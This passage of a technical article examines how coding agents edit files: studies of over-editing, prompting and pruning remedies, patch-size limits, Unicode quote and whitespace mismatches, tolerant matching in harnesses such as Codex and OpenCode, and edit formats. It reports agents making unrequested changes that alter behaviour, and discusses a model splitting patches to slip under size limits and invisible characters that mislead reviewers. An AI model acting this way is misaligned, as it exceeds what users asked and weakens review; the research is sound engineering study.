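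A system can also restrict a rewrite before it happens. *RevGuard* first sets a contract for a particular version of the document, stating what the agent may change and what must stay the same. The agent can prepare and preview its edit, but it cannot widen the contract unnoticed while the edit is pending. This gives an agent that makes larger edits some of the protection of a patch, and it also limits how much the agent may change, which exact matching doesn't. However, one language model proposes the contract and another reviews it before an ordinary program produces the final version, so if both models misread the request, the system may protect the wrong text.

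## Patches that apply cleanly but change too much

A patch can match exactly and leave the rest of the file alone but still change far more than the user asked for. Researchers call an edit over-editing when it changes more than the task requires, even if the result passes its tests. Over-editing is harder to measure than damage to the surrounding text because someone first has to establish how much change the task required.

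### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

One way to show that a patch changes too much is to break working code on purpose, because the smallest repair is then to undo the breakage. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs, such as a flipped comparison or an off-by-one index, in each of 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with solutions and tests. They kept a function only if its tests then failed. The functions averaged about ten lines. Half needed only a single token changed back, and none needed changes to more than two lines.

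Each model received a broken function with a description of its purpose and returned a repaired version. The researchers scored the repairs that passed the tests by their excess edit distance:

E(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the broken function, G is the correct original and M is the model's repair. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Comments and formatting do not count. The model's score is its excess distance, d(M, C) − d(G, C), and a score of zero means the model changed no more than it had to. If C has 100 tokens and one is wrong, d(G, C) is 0.01. If the model corrects that token but also inserts 100 tokens of input checks, d(M, C) is 101/200, or 0.505, and the score is 0.495.

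One function needed a boundary corrected on a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which validated the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Its version and the one-line repair both pass all five tests. The researchers then ran the same function through 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose repairs always passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so fixing the bug did not require a long patch.

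The models in this experiment returned the whole function, which may have encouraged them to rewrite it. But GPT-5.4 could have sent the same change as exact-match patches, and all of them would have applied.

A large excess could also mean that the model found a different but equally good repair. To check, one annotator examined 100 passing repairs with high excess scores and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives, and four were unclear. Separately, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 95 percent of cases and more faithful to the original in 97 percent. So for two repairs of the same small bug, the measure agrees closely with reviewers' preferences.

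The largest rewrites were rarely cosmetic. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, allowing several labels for each. Nearly two thirds added broad checks or fallbacks, and about as many wrote a new solution instead of correcting the existing one. About a third changed what the function returned, its side effects or whether it altered its inputs. These changes are the most worrying because other code may depend on the old behaviour. However, models that repeated the labelling agreed only moderately on which repairs belonged in this group.

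Good programming ability did not prevent over-editing. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort repaired 82 percent of the functions, but its excess was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between fixing bugs and limiting edits. It defines precision as the share of a model's edited lines that helped to fix a planted bug, with an allowance of a line or two per bug. On programs with up to four one-line bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76 percent of the time with a precision of only 40 percent, even though the prompt asked for minimal edits. Newer models were more precise on a harder set that included bugs in real repositories, but GPT-5.5 still passed the tests more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84 percent against 76) with lower precision (61 percent against 78).

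### Counting unneeded code in whole repositories

A planted bug has a known smallest repair, but an issue in a real project may have several good fixes, perhaps in different files. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) avoided choosing among them by removing pieces of finished patches one at a time and checking whether the tests still passed.

The researchers studied 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, with 18 models. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 Python tasks from the benchmark that Anthropic used for its early agent. The other 932 were on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages. The researchers replayed each trajectory, the full sequence of the agent's actions and their results, to find which step wrote each block of changed lines. Then they reverted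 one block at a time, keeping the rest of the patch, and reran the task's tests, counting the block as needed if the tests failed.

An invented bug report illustrates the method. In it, `parse_date("")` raises an error instead of returning `None`. The agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, a type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. The test fails only when the fix is reverted, so only one of the four blocks is needed.

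Copilot CLI edits files mostly by replacing strings and applying patches, so much of the unneeded code in this study probably passed some check on the old text.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model working as an agent changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally fixed the issue. But 61 percent of the extra edits were to tests and 13 percent were to documentation. Counting only lines of code, the median model changed 0.86 times as many as the developer.

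The added tests were often useful. When the researchers planted 1,962 bugs in the patched code, the agents' new tests caught 68 percent of them, compared with 46 percent for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77 percent for the benchmark's own tests. Someone who asked for a one-line fix may still not want 80 lines of tests, but extra tests are different from needless code in the program.

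About 11 percent of the code blocks in an average patch were unneeded. This average understates the problem because more than half of the patches had only one code block, which is needed by definition. In patches with at least two code blocks, about a quarter of those blocks were unneeded, similar to the 27 percent in developers' patches. On DeepSWE, where agents build features and patches have about six times as many blocks, about 20 percent of the code blocks in an agent's average patch were unneeded, and most of the extra edits were code.

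The unneeded code usually affects how the program behaves, so a reviewer can't skip it as harmless. The researchers had a model write short scripts that called the changed code, and compared the results with and without each unneeded block. Removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 89 percent of cases, for example by making it raise an error on an input close to the ones tested.

Some of these changes were probably right, because tests do not cover everything a good fix should do. In 36 percent of the unneeded blocks, the agent's code behaved like the developer's patch, which suggests the change was useful but the tests did not check for it. In 45 percent, the agent changed something the developer had left alone.

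How agents compare with people depends on how one treats these cases. The table gives the percentage of code blocks needed in the average SWE-bench Verified patch, under three definitions.

| A block is needed if... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| the task's tests fail without it | 88.7 | 86.4 |
| the tests fail, or it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch | 92.5 | 97.0 |
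| the tests fail, or it changes behaviour at all | 97.8 | 97.0 |

Under the task tests alone, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers, and only three left more, all versions of Gemini Flash. The stricter comparison with the developer's patch reverses the average result, from 2.3 points in the agents' favour to 4.5 points against them. But that comparison favours developers, because any effect of a developer's block is by definition in the developer's patch. It reclassified 84 percent of the developers' unneeded blocks as needed, but only 35 percent of the agents'. The last definition has the opposite fault, because it counts every side effect as useful.

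It is unclear whether agents over-edit more than people do, but the gap is only a few points either way. The choice of model matters more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81 percent of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

### Asking for a smaller change

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to preserve the original code. In the experiment with planted bugs, the ordinary request ended "Fix and complete my function." In another version, Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". This lowered the excess in all 50 combinations of models and settings, and the average fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of functions repaired on the first attempt (Pass@1) rose by 2.3 percentage points. The models that over-edited most improved most. GPT-5.5 at high effort fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude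 Opus 4.7 had little room to improve.

Chai and colleagues found an even stronger effect when they removed a request for minimal edits. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision dropped by 40 points, which suggests that the instruction was the main reason its edits had stayed small.

On whole repositories, asking for small patches seems to achieve much less. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 automatic repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. Systems explicitly prompted to make small patches changed an average of 209 percent more lines than the developers did, compared with 191 percent more for systems without that instruction. Systems using search-and-replace or other structured formats produced somewhat smaller patches than those using ordinary diffs, but the difference in total lines changed was not statistically significant.

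There are good reasons to expect a weaker effect in a repository:

- With a ten-line function and a one-token bug, keeping the original code is almost the whole answer. In a repository, much of the excess consists of new tests and documentation, which an agent can add without touching the original code at all.
- The agent has to discover what the fix is. It may add a check, find that a test still fails, and add something else without removing the check. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, systems that revised their patches repeatedly changed 406 percent more lines than developers, against 96 percent for those that did not. Chai and colleagues likewise found that retries with test results helped models to pass more tests, but did not make their edits more precise.
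- A model cannot easily tell which parts of a working patch are surplus. With a planted bug, everything apart from the bug is known to work. In a real issue, an extra check may be clutter or may handle a case that the report forgot to mention.

The repository evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Luo and colleagues compared different systems with different models, not the same system with and without the instruction, and they describe the result as an association. Systems whose prompts only implied that the patch should be small did best, with 50 percent more lines than developers. It would be odd for a hint to work when an explicit instruction did not, so other differences between the systems probably explain much of the pattern. Test files and scripts also greatly inflated the averages of a few systems. Goel and colleagues planned an experiment on preservation prompts in a single agent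 but did not run it. Until someone does, it is sensible to add the instruction, which takes only a few words and improved results on small functions, but not to rely on it for a long task.

### Cutting a patch down afterwards

Of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks that Goel and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, agents wrote 83 percent while writing the fix itself and only 154 blocks while exploring or debugging. A harness that deleted debugging leftovers at the end of the run would therefore remove little of the unneeded code. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed barely helped either, because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

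The researchers therefore tried two ways of trimming the finished patch. In the self-audit, they asked the model, or in some cases a related one, to justify each block of the model's diff and drop any it could not justify. In automatic pruning, a program reverted blocks one at a time and kept each reversion if the tests still passed. The program used only tests that would be available in ordinary work, which were the agent's own and, in one version, also the project's existing ones. The researchers could prune only 2,495 patches, because the others had no suitable test command or did not pass reliably before pruning.

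| Method | Unneeded code removed (%) | Removed code that was unneeded (%) | Patches that still passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 35.5 | 65.7 | 98.2 |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 66.5 | 39.6 | 86.6 |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 67.3 | 46.3 | 89.1 |

The first two columns use the stricter definition, which counts a block as needed if it matches the developer's behaviour. By that definition, more than half of the code that pruning removed was needed. Most of the patches that lost needed code still passed the benchmark's tests, but only because the tests did not cover the lost behaviour. Pruning can therefore turn an overly broad patch into an incomplete one without changing the test results.

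The self-audit is safer but finds only about a third of the unneeded code. Removing only the blocks that both methods selected was no better. Of those removals, 68 percent were correct, but they eliminated only 27 percent of the unneeded code. For now, a self-audit is probably more useful for showing a reviewer which blocks to question than for removing code automatically.

RECAP, built by Luo and colleagues, rewrites a finished patch instead of only deleting from it. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on pairs of long and short patches for the same problem. Applied to the output of four repair systems, RECAP reduced the average patch from 242 percent more changed lines than the developer's to 4 percent more. Out of 500 tasks, each system solved between 4 fewer and 24 more than it had without RECAP.

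Those totals don't show how many correct patches the tool broke. With OpenHands, an open-source agent, it repaired 23 failing patches but broke 19 correct ones. When the researchers kept a rewritten patch only if it passed the benchmark's tests, every system solved more tasks, but developers working on a new issue don't have those tests. The specialised training did seem to matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to shorten the same patches, also made them much smaller but lost between 29 and 44 solved tasks per system.

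### What a limit on patch size can do

A harness could also refuse any patch above a certain size. This is easy to build because the harness already has both halves of the patch and can count their lines. A limit of 20 lines would have stopped GPT-5.4's answer to the one-line bug.

Limiting the size of each patch does not limit the total change. An agent that sends k patches of up to L lines each can change up to kL lines in total, and nothing limits k during a long run. GPT-5.4's 60 inserted lines would fit into three patches of 20. The model might split a patch this way without trying to evade the rule, since being told that a patch is too large naturally prompts it to send the patch in pieces. A reviewer who sees each piece separately may also find it harder to notice how far the change has spread.

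Unneeded changes can look necessary when they depend on each other. Suppose an agent adds an unwanted helper function in one patch and a call to it in another. Reverting only the helper breaks the program, so the helper seems necessary when its patch is tested alone, even though both patches could be removed. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method. They reverted blocks one at a time, so they might have missed larger groups that could be removed together.

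A better limit applies to the difference between the files at the start of the task and the files now. An agent cannot avoid it by splitting the change into smaller patches, and code the agent wrote and later deleted does not count. It also covers files the agent altered by running a command, which a limit inside the editing tool would miss. An agent or a user could still spread the work over several tasks or pull requests. That is good practice if each part makes sense by itself, but it defeats the limit if nobody reviews the parts together.

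Choosing the line limit is the harder problem. Zhu and colleagues knew the smallest repair because they had planted the bug, but a harness has no such reference for a new request. Renaming a widely used function may require changes to hundreds of lines, while 30 lines may be far too many for fixing a wrong comparison. Counting tests towards the limit would also make agents less likely to write them.

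Size is also a poor guide to which code is surplus. Goel and colleagues tested whether a block's size could identify blocks outside every function the developer had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, size scored 0.48, while their test of removing the block scored 0.72. Developers in the experiment with planted bugs did prefer smaller repairs, but they were comparing two solutions to the same small problem, whereas a harness has only one solution to a problem of unknown size.

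Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to limit its edits by subtracting the excess edit distance from its reward, so that a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failed one. On kinds of bugs absent from its training, the model made much smaller edits than models trained in most other ways and repaired about as many functions. It also kept its general programming ability. But these exercises always needed only a few local corrections, so the penalty rarely conflicted with the task.

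In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) used changes from real pull requests in Rust. They found that models tend to change other models' code more than their own, which held for four open-weight models in 14 of 16 comparisons. A strict prompt did not reliably reduce the size of a small model's edits. They then trained that model with a reward that combined test results with a penalty for edit size relative to the developer's edit. Training roughly halved the size of its edits, and the model passed more tests on code from the other models.

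The trained model also returned the function unchanged about a fifth of the time, and it often failed to complete a rename. In one task, it only had to replace the name `LexError` with `Reject`, but it kept the old return type and made an unrequested change instead. A strict limit in a harness could have a similar effect, since the surest way to stay under it is to leave part of the work undone.

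A limit is therefore more useful as a trigger for review than as a reason to reject a patch. The harness could count tests separately, pause when the total change to the program's code passes a certain size, and ask the user whether the task needs that much change. This would catch many runaway edits while they are still small enough to read, but it would not catch short edits that are wrong. More than 90 percent of the functions that Zhu and colleagues broke could be repaired by changing one or two tokens, and a patch that introduced any of those bugs would pass every size limit discussed here.

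## Quotation marks, spaces and other characters that break the match

Exact matching also rejects small, correct patches, sometimes because of a single character. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes both the straight apostrophe on most keyboards (U+0027) and the curly apostrophe that word processors substitute for it (U+2019). They look nearly the same in many fonts, but in UTF-8, the usual encoding for source code, the straight one is one byte and the curly one is three.

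Suppose a JavaScript file contains the line `const text = 'We can’t do this'`, with a curly apostrophe in "can’t", and the user wants "this" changed to "that". The model quotes the line with a straight apostrophe. The bytes for that one word are:

```
in the file:     can’t    63 61 6e e2 80 99 74
in the patch:    can't    63 61 6e 27 74
```

The harness finds no occurrence of the old text and returns an error. The model may then reread the file, see the curly apostrophe and write the straight one again.

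It is worse if the harness overlooks the difference and applies the patch. The new line is then `const text = 'We can't do that'`. JavaScript treats the apostrophe in "can't" as the end of the string, and the program no longer runs. The line comes from *Inability to work with files with smart/curly quotes/apostrophes*, a January 2025 thread on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor. The user who started it described this kind of damage with Claude Sonnet 3.5. In a README file, the same substitution would cause no error, so it could easily go unnoticed.

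Strict matching offers some protection here. It rejects a patch from a model that always straightens apostrophes if the old text includes a curly one. A patch also can't change apostrophes outside the text it replaces. By contrast, another Cursor user in 2025, in *Unicode apostrophes get replaced with ASCII apostophes in all edits*, had to decline hundreds of unrelated changes one by one. A model could still copy the old text correctly and then straighten the apostrophe in the new text.

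Other characters cause the same trouble:

| Character | Bytes in the file | Bytes in the patch | Possible damage if the patch applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | e2 80 94 | 2d | Readers see a hyphen |
| Non-breaking space | c2 a0 | 20 | A line breaks between a number and its unit |
| Tab | 09 | 20 20 20 20 | Python or a makefile rejects the line |
| Windows line ending | 0d 0a | 0a | The file has mixed line endings |
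| Two spaces at the end of a line | 20 20 0a | 0a | A line break in Markdown disappears |
| é as a single character | c3 a9 | 65 cc 81 | Two words that look identical compare as different |

In the last row, the patch contains a plain e followed by a separate accent, which editors display as the same letter. Line endings matter only when the old text covers more than one line. The patch can also contain typographic characters where the file has plain ones.

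A model can often avoid the problem by choosing a different anchor. In the example, it could replace `do this` with `do that`, leaving the apostrophe out of the match, provided that `do this` occurs only once. *Edit Tool Unicode Failure Workaround* (2026), a user's February note about Claude Code, recommends rewriting the whole file instead. That is a poor remedy if the model is the one changing the characters, because it could then change all of them.

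### How often string replacement fails

The clearest production figures come from Sweep, which makes a coding agent for JetBrains code editors. Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* reports that about 13 percent of string replacements failed, compared with under 1 percent of file reads and searches. In 77 percent of the failures, or roughly one replacement in ten, the old text was not in the file.

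Invisible spaces caused much of this. Claude often puts spaces on otherwise blank lines. JetBrains editors remove trailing spaces on saving by default, but the conversation still contained the version with spaces, so when Claude later quoted that code for another edit, it no longer matched the file. Sweep began removing the spaces from blank lines in the new text before inserting it, and corrected Claude's earlier message in the conversation to match. The error rate fell from 13 to 8 percent. If the whole drop came from missing-text errors, these spaces had caused about half of them.

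This comparison covers one company's product before and after a change, so other agents may have quite different rates. An agent that writes directly to disk, with no editor reformatting its work, would not have had this problem.

Two studies of SWE-bench Verified show roughly how much the number of failed edits varies between models, but not how many failures involve characters such as quotation marks or spaces. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) counted errors in agents' logs and found 0.85 failed text edits per task for GPT-5, 1.1 for GPT-5-mini and 13 for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. It attributes most of these failures to exact matching and whitespace, but that attribution is hard to rely on because it also reports that the logs contained no "no text found" messages.

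*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) examined 4,000 trajectories from two agents and four models. Edits whose old text could not be found were more common in runs that did not solve the task. Hard tasks probably also lead to more edits and therefore more chances to fail, so the failed edits may reflect a task's difficulty as much as they cause the run to fail. Weaker models had more editing failures than Claude Sonnet 4. In the most extreme example, an agent using the small model Devstral tried string replacement on one file 183 times without success before reaching its cost limit. This is a reason for a harness to limit identical retries, whatever caused the mismatch.

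### Where the wrong characters come from

The harness is the best-documented cause of these mismatches, because developers can read its code and test a fix. In February 2026, Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code 2.1.47 listed a fix for an editing tool that had been "silently corrupting Unicode curly quotes" by turning them into straight ones. A user could have blamed the model for the tool's error.

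The harness also determines how the model sees a file. Claude Code adds a number to each line it shows, and finisky reports that the model frequently copies these numbers into its old text, so the harness strips them before matching. This is usually right, but a careless version of the rule could damage a data file whose lines actually begin with a number and a tab. Finisky also says Anthropic's API shortens certain tags that the model might confuse with control markers. The model sees and quotes only the short form, so Claude Code converts it back to the full one.

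Tabs may cause the same problem. In *Claude Code's Edit Tool Has a Tabs Problem*, a user whose edits kept failing concluded that tabs look like spaces in the model's view of a file. A saved note telling Claude to use tabs solved the problem. This is one person's diagnosis, and the note would have helped just as much if the model could distinguish tabs from spaces but tended to write spaces.

Some errors arise before the harness receives the patch. In 2026, a user of Cursor 2.6.21 with Claude Opus 4.5 had a project inside a folder with a curly apostrophe in its name. The agent's editing tools reported success but wrote to a new folder with a straight apostrophe, while its reading tool still used the original. In the thread *Cursor created duplicate directories with different Unicode apostrophe, causing silent write failures*, Cursor's staff said that the model straightens the apostrophe when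 it generates the arguments of a tool call. Cursor sees only what Anthropic's API returns, so the change could come from the model or the API, but not from Cursor's own matching code.

The reason a model would do this is less certain. Tokenization may contribute, since a straight apostrophe is often part of a very common token, while a curly one may need a rarer token or several. Training may also contribute, since the two apostrophes are interchangeable in most prose, so a model could learn to treat them as equivalent, and most source code uses the straight one. Finisky mentions both explanations only as possibilities.

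Some Cursor users in 2025 concluded that Sonnet 3.5 couldn't output curly quotes. That can't be true of Claude models generally, since finisky describes them producing curly quotes where the file has straight ones.

*Better Models*, an essay from July 2026, suggests another way that training could matter. Claude Code quietly repairs many malformed tool calls, including broken Unicode escapes (codes that stand for characters). If Anthropic trains its models inside a similar harness, training doesn't penalize these mistakes, and a model may keep making them in a stricter harness. The hypothesis is plausible, but in the failures behind it, newer Claude models added invented field names to their edits, and the old and new text was correct to the byte. These failures show that a newer model can be worse at using an unfamiliar tool, but not that it copies characters less accurately.

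Character errors continued into the second half of 2026. Aident AI's *Claude Code Korean Text Corrupted?* describes reports from August that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote correct Korean in its replies but wrong syllables in its tool calls. It suggests telling the model to write Korean directly instead of as escape codes, where a wrong digit produces a different syllable rather than an obvious error. The reports concern questions and labels, and Aident AI is a vendor writing on its own blog, so they are only a sign that the problem persists.

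When an edit fails near unusual characters, they are not always the cause. The January 2026 thread *Agent had problems trying to replace text containing `“Hi!”` curly quotes* describes tests in Cursor in which exact replacement of the curly quotes worked. The failed edit had used the search pattern `.*Hi!.*` in a tool that accepts only literal text.

Instructions can help with some of this. *AT-AT* (2026), a system that rewrites tool descriptions after analysing agents' trajectories, changed the description of OpenCode's editing tool. The new version includes an instruction to reread the file after a failed match and "copy the exact bytes", including spaces and line endings. The system changed several other sentences at the same time, so the effect of this instruction alone is unknown. Instructions also can't help a model copy characters that the harness never showed it.

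### Tolerant matching, step by step

Tolerant matching usually runs a series of searches, each with a looser rule than the last. SamSaffron's audit describes four rules in Codex, which compares whole lines. Codex first looks for the lines exactly as the model wrote them. If that fails, it ignores spaces at the end of each line, then at both ends, and finally also treats typographic punctuation as equal to plain punctuation. Each looser rule allows some correct patches to apply that would otherwise fail, but also makes some new mistakes possible.

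Ignoring spaces at the end of a line is the safest step and would have prevented many of Sweep's failures. The risk is confusing two lines that differ only in those spaces, which rarely matter outside Markdown and some data files.

Ignoring indentation is riskier, because in Python the indentation determines what a line does. Suppose a user wants this function to return 0 when it can't find an item:

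```python
def find_price(items, name):
    for item in items:
        if item.name == name:
            if item.sold_out:
                return None
            return item.price
    return None
```

The model quotes the last line but indents it with a tab. A harness that ignores indentation and takes the first match will edit the other `return None`, which handles items that have sold out. Codex would write the model's tab into the file, and Python would at least reject the result. Gemini CLI changes the new text's indentation to match the file. This correction helps when the harness has found the right line, but when it has picked the wrong one, the correction prevents the error that might have revealed the mistake.

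A narrower rule avoids much of this risk. *editblock* (2026), an open-source matcher based on Aider's, accepts different indentation only if every line is off by the same amount. This preserves the lines' relative indentation, so a longer anchor keeps most of its information. The rule makes no difference for a single line, as in the example.

Treating punctuation as equal fixes the curly apostrophe. Codex's source code converts the common curly quotes to straight ones, seven kinds of dash and minus sign to a hyphen, and unusual spaces to an ordinary space. It does not combine a letter with a separate accent, so the é in the table would still fail. The danger is greatest in code that deals with punctuation:

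```python
text = text.replace("–", "-")
text = text.replace("—", "-")
```

The first line replaces the shorter en dash and the second replaces the em dash. Codex's conversion makes the two lines identical. If the model writes a hyphen where the em dash should be, the program finds the en dash line first and changes it instead.

Other harnesses go on to approximate matching. OpenCode can accept a block whose first and last lines match the old text, even if the lines between them do not. When there are several such blocks, it compares the middle lines using

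similarity = 1 − d / L

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one passage into the other and L is the length of the longer passage. A candidate then needs a similarity of at least 0.3. When there is only one, the threshold is zero, so the middle can be completely different.

This lets a patch apply even when the model has misquoted a comment or a variable name in the middle of a function, but it also lets the harness replace code that the model never quoted. An OpenCode user reported that one edit cut a document from 453 lines to 266 without a warning, and blamed old text that had matched a much longer passage than intended. Approximate matching could cause this, though the report does not establish that it did.

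The order of the steps also matters. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a chain of nine steps much like OpenCode's. In both, the harness compares first and last lines in the third step, before it tries treating several spaces as one. If a patch has one extra space between two words, the harness can therefore apply a rule that tolerates different code before it tries a stricter rule that could find the match.

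When its other rules fail, Gemini CLI asks a model to repair the anchor. It sends the model the file and the failed old text, and requests the smallest correction that will match. This can fix almost any misquotation, but a match is then no longer evidence that the first model correctly identified the code it was replacing, because the second model can look up text that fits. If the first model tries to edit a function that doesn't exist, the second may offer the nearest real one. The repair also takes time, up to a limit of 40 seconds. SamSaffron recommends starting with the simpler rules and leaving out model repair at first.

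### When to prefer an error

Requiring a single match at every step prevents many wrong edits. Syvokon, in *edit_file_tool*, changed a Zed tool that had been editing the first of several matches. It now returns an error requesting more surrounding text. Yash1927 (2026), in *fix(core): stop replace from editing the wrong similar block*, proposed a similar change for Gemini CLI in May, after finding that the tool's approximate matching could edit a similar block with different names.

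*defect-tools 0.1.0-alpha.6*, the source code of another open-source harness, requires a unique match under each rule and tries the next rule if it finds several matches. That would have stopped the wrong edit in `find_price`, because two lines contain `return None`. A unique match can still be wrong if the line the model meant is missing and only one other line resembles it.

Whether a looser rule is worth having depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose a rejected patch costs r in tokens and time to retry, a wrong edit costs w to find and repair, and a fraction q of the matches that the rule accepts are wrong. The rule pays for itself only if qw is less than (1 − q)r, or

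q < r / (r + w)

If a wrong edit is 50 times as bad as a retry, the matching rule must be wrong less than about 2 percent of the time. Ignoring trailing spaces very likely meets that standard. Approximate matching may be wrong more often, and its error rate is hard to measure because accepting a wrong match produces no error message.

A harness can also keep the strict rule but make the retry easier. When editblock finds no match, it can show the model the most similar lines in the file. It also counts exact occurrences, so it doesn't report text as missing when it occurs three times. The model still has to send a patch that matches, and a person following the run can see what the model got wrong.

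### Putting the file's own characters back

Even when the harness accepts the curly apostrophe as a match, the new text still has a straight one. The chain in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* returns the matched passage from the file itself, so the harness removes the right characters, but it still has to correct the text it inserts.

One way is to use the difference between the model's old text and its new text:

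1. The harness finds the passage in the file that corresponds to the old text, and records which characters correspond to each other.
2. It compares the model's old and new text to find what the model meant to change.
3. Where the two agree, it copies the characters from the file. Where they differ, it uses the new text.

In the example, the old and new lines differ only in "this" and "that". The harness takes everything else from the file, including the curly apostrophe in "can’t" and the straight ones around the string, and writes `const text = 'We can’t do that'`.

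Claude Code has a simpler rule. According to finisky, if a match succeeds only when the harness ignores quote style, the harness converts straight quotes in the new text to the file's curly style. Such a rule has to distinguish the apostrophe in "can't" from the quotes that begin and end the string, because making those curly would also break the code.

Neither method is reliable for text the model adds. If the new line is `'We can't do this and won't try'`, the apostrophe in "can't" has a counterpart in the file but the one in "won't" does not, so copying from the file would leave the second one straight and end the string there. A syntax check after the edit would catch this in JavaScript, but not in a README.

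Restoring characters can also undo the change a user asked for. If the user wants straight quotes throughout a document and the model writes straight quotes in both halves of the patch, the harness will detect no difference between them and leave the curly quotes in place. A harness is therefore safer if it restores characters only after a tolerant match and reports to the model that it has done so.

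Line endings are easier to handle because they usually follow one style throughout a file. Claude Code detects the style and the encoding when it reads a file, uses Unix line endings for matching, and restores the original style when it writes. A file that mixes styles needs more care, because writing it back in a single style would change lines the patch didn't edit.

### Characters that a reviewer cannot see

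These errors are hard for a person to spot in a diff. If an edit changes one word and straightens an apostrophe in the same line, the diff marks the whole line as changed, and the reader naturally looks at the word. Replacing a non-breaking space with an ordinary one may leave no visible change. Small tools can help, such as *Curly Quote and Em Dash Highlighter* (2026), which colours and counts typographic characters in pasted text, but someone has to suspect a problem before using one.

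The same weakness allows deliberate deception. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) lists four kinds of misleading characters in source code: those that reverse the direction of displayed text, those that are invisible, those that delete a neighbouring character from the display, and those that look like a different letter, as the Cyrillic а looks like the Latin a. Two variables can then have names that look identical but that the computer treats as different. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies this to approval prompts, where a person could allow a command that differs from the one on the screen.

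An exact match detects any of these characters in the old text because it compares bytes, not appearances. It does not check the new text, where an attacker would want to put them. A harness can search the added lines for suspicious characters and show their Unicode numbers beside the diff. Flagging every character outside the basic English set would soon become tiresome in a project with Korean or French text, so a useful warning would cover only invisible characters, characters that change the direction of text, and names that mix alphabets. A separate note would appear whenever an edit changes punctuation or spacing in otherwise identical text.

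## Other edit formats, and what each costs in tokens and time

An exact-match patch requires the model to retype text that is already on disk, so a single mismatched character, such as a curly apostrophe, can make it fail. Other edit formats require less retyping, or replace it with something that may be easier for the model to produce, such as a line number. In 2023, Aider's developers compared two ways of writing the same operation and found that the choice of format can make a large difference.

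GPT-4 Turbo often wrote a comment such as "add logic here" instead of the code itself. Aider built a benchmark of 89 Python tasks to provoke this behavior. In each task, the model had to move a long method out of its class in a large file. An automatic check compared the size of the moved code with the original, so a placeholder comment would fail. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 20 percent of the tasks with search/replace blocks and 61 percent with ordinary diffs without line numbers.

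Laziness explains only part of this gain. Tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4, but successes rose by about 36. Both formats located the change by its text, so the difference was in the notation. Aider's guess is that a diff encourages a model to be rigorous because it looks like input for a program. Other parts of the design also mattered. Aider told the model to replace whole blocks of code instead of scattered lines, and editing errors rose by 30 to 50 percent without this instruction. On an older set of exercises, errors rose ninefold when Aider turned off its tolerant matching.

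The models in that test are long out of date, and newer ones mostly do better with search/replace. But the result showed that a benchmark score can depend heavily on how the model has to write its answer.

### What the model has to write

The table compares six formats in their basic form.

| Format | What the model writes | How the program finds the place | Is a stale file detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
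| Exact-match patch | The old text and the new text | It searches for the old text | Yes, if the quoted text has changed |
| Line-numbered diff | Line numbers, old lines, new lines and usually some context | It goes to the line number | Only if the program compares the old lines with the file |
| Line hashes | Short tags for the first and last lines, and the new text | It goes to the line number and checks the tag | Usually, if a tagged line has changed or moved |
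| Whole-function rewrite | The old function and the new one | It searches for the old function | Yes, if the function has changed |
| Copying by line reference | The line numbers of passages to keep, and the new text | It copies those lines from the file | No |
| Whole-file rewrite | The complete new file | It replaces everything | No |

A harness can add a staleness check to any of these formats, so the last column matters most in harnesses without one.

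### Line-numbered diffs

Models are often bad at producing line numbers, though programs can follow them perfectly. Cheng and colleagues also tested numbered diffs and whole files in their experiment on short and long anchors. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved on the first attempt after separate training for each format.

| Format | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
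| Numbered diff, changed lines only | 14.07 |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the source code | 31.13 |
| Numbered diff with three lines of context | 33.15 |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the source code | 37.66 |
| Content-anchored diff with at least three lines of context | 54.43 |
| Whole file | 57.07 |
| Function-level diff | 57.32 |
| Function-level diff or whole file, whichever the model chooses | 57.95 |

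Showing the model line numbers in the code more than doubled the lowest score, so part of the difficulty was counting lines. But even with line numbers and three lines of context, the model solved far fewer tasks than when it located the change by content.

The numbered diffs almost always applied, because the researchers' patch program made each edit at the stated line without checking what was there. A code checker then found extensive damage. A stricter program would have rejected many of these wrong edits with an error message, which is safer but does not complete the task.

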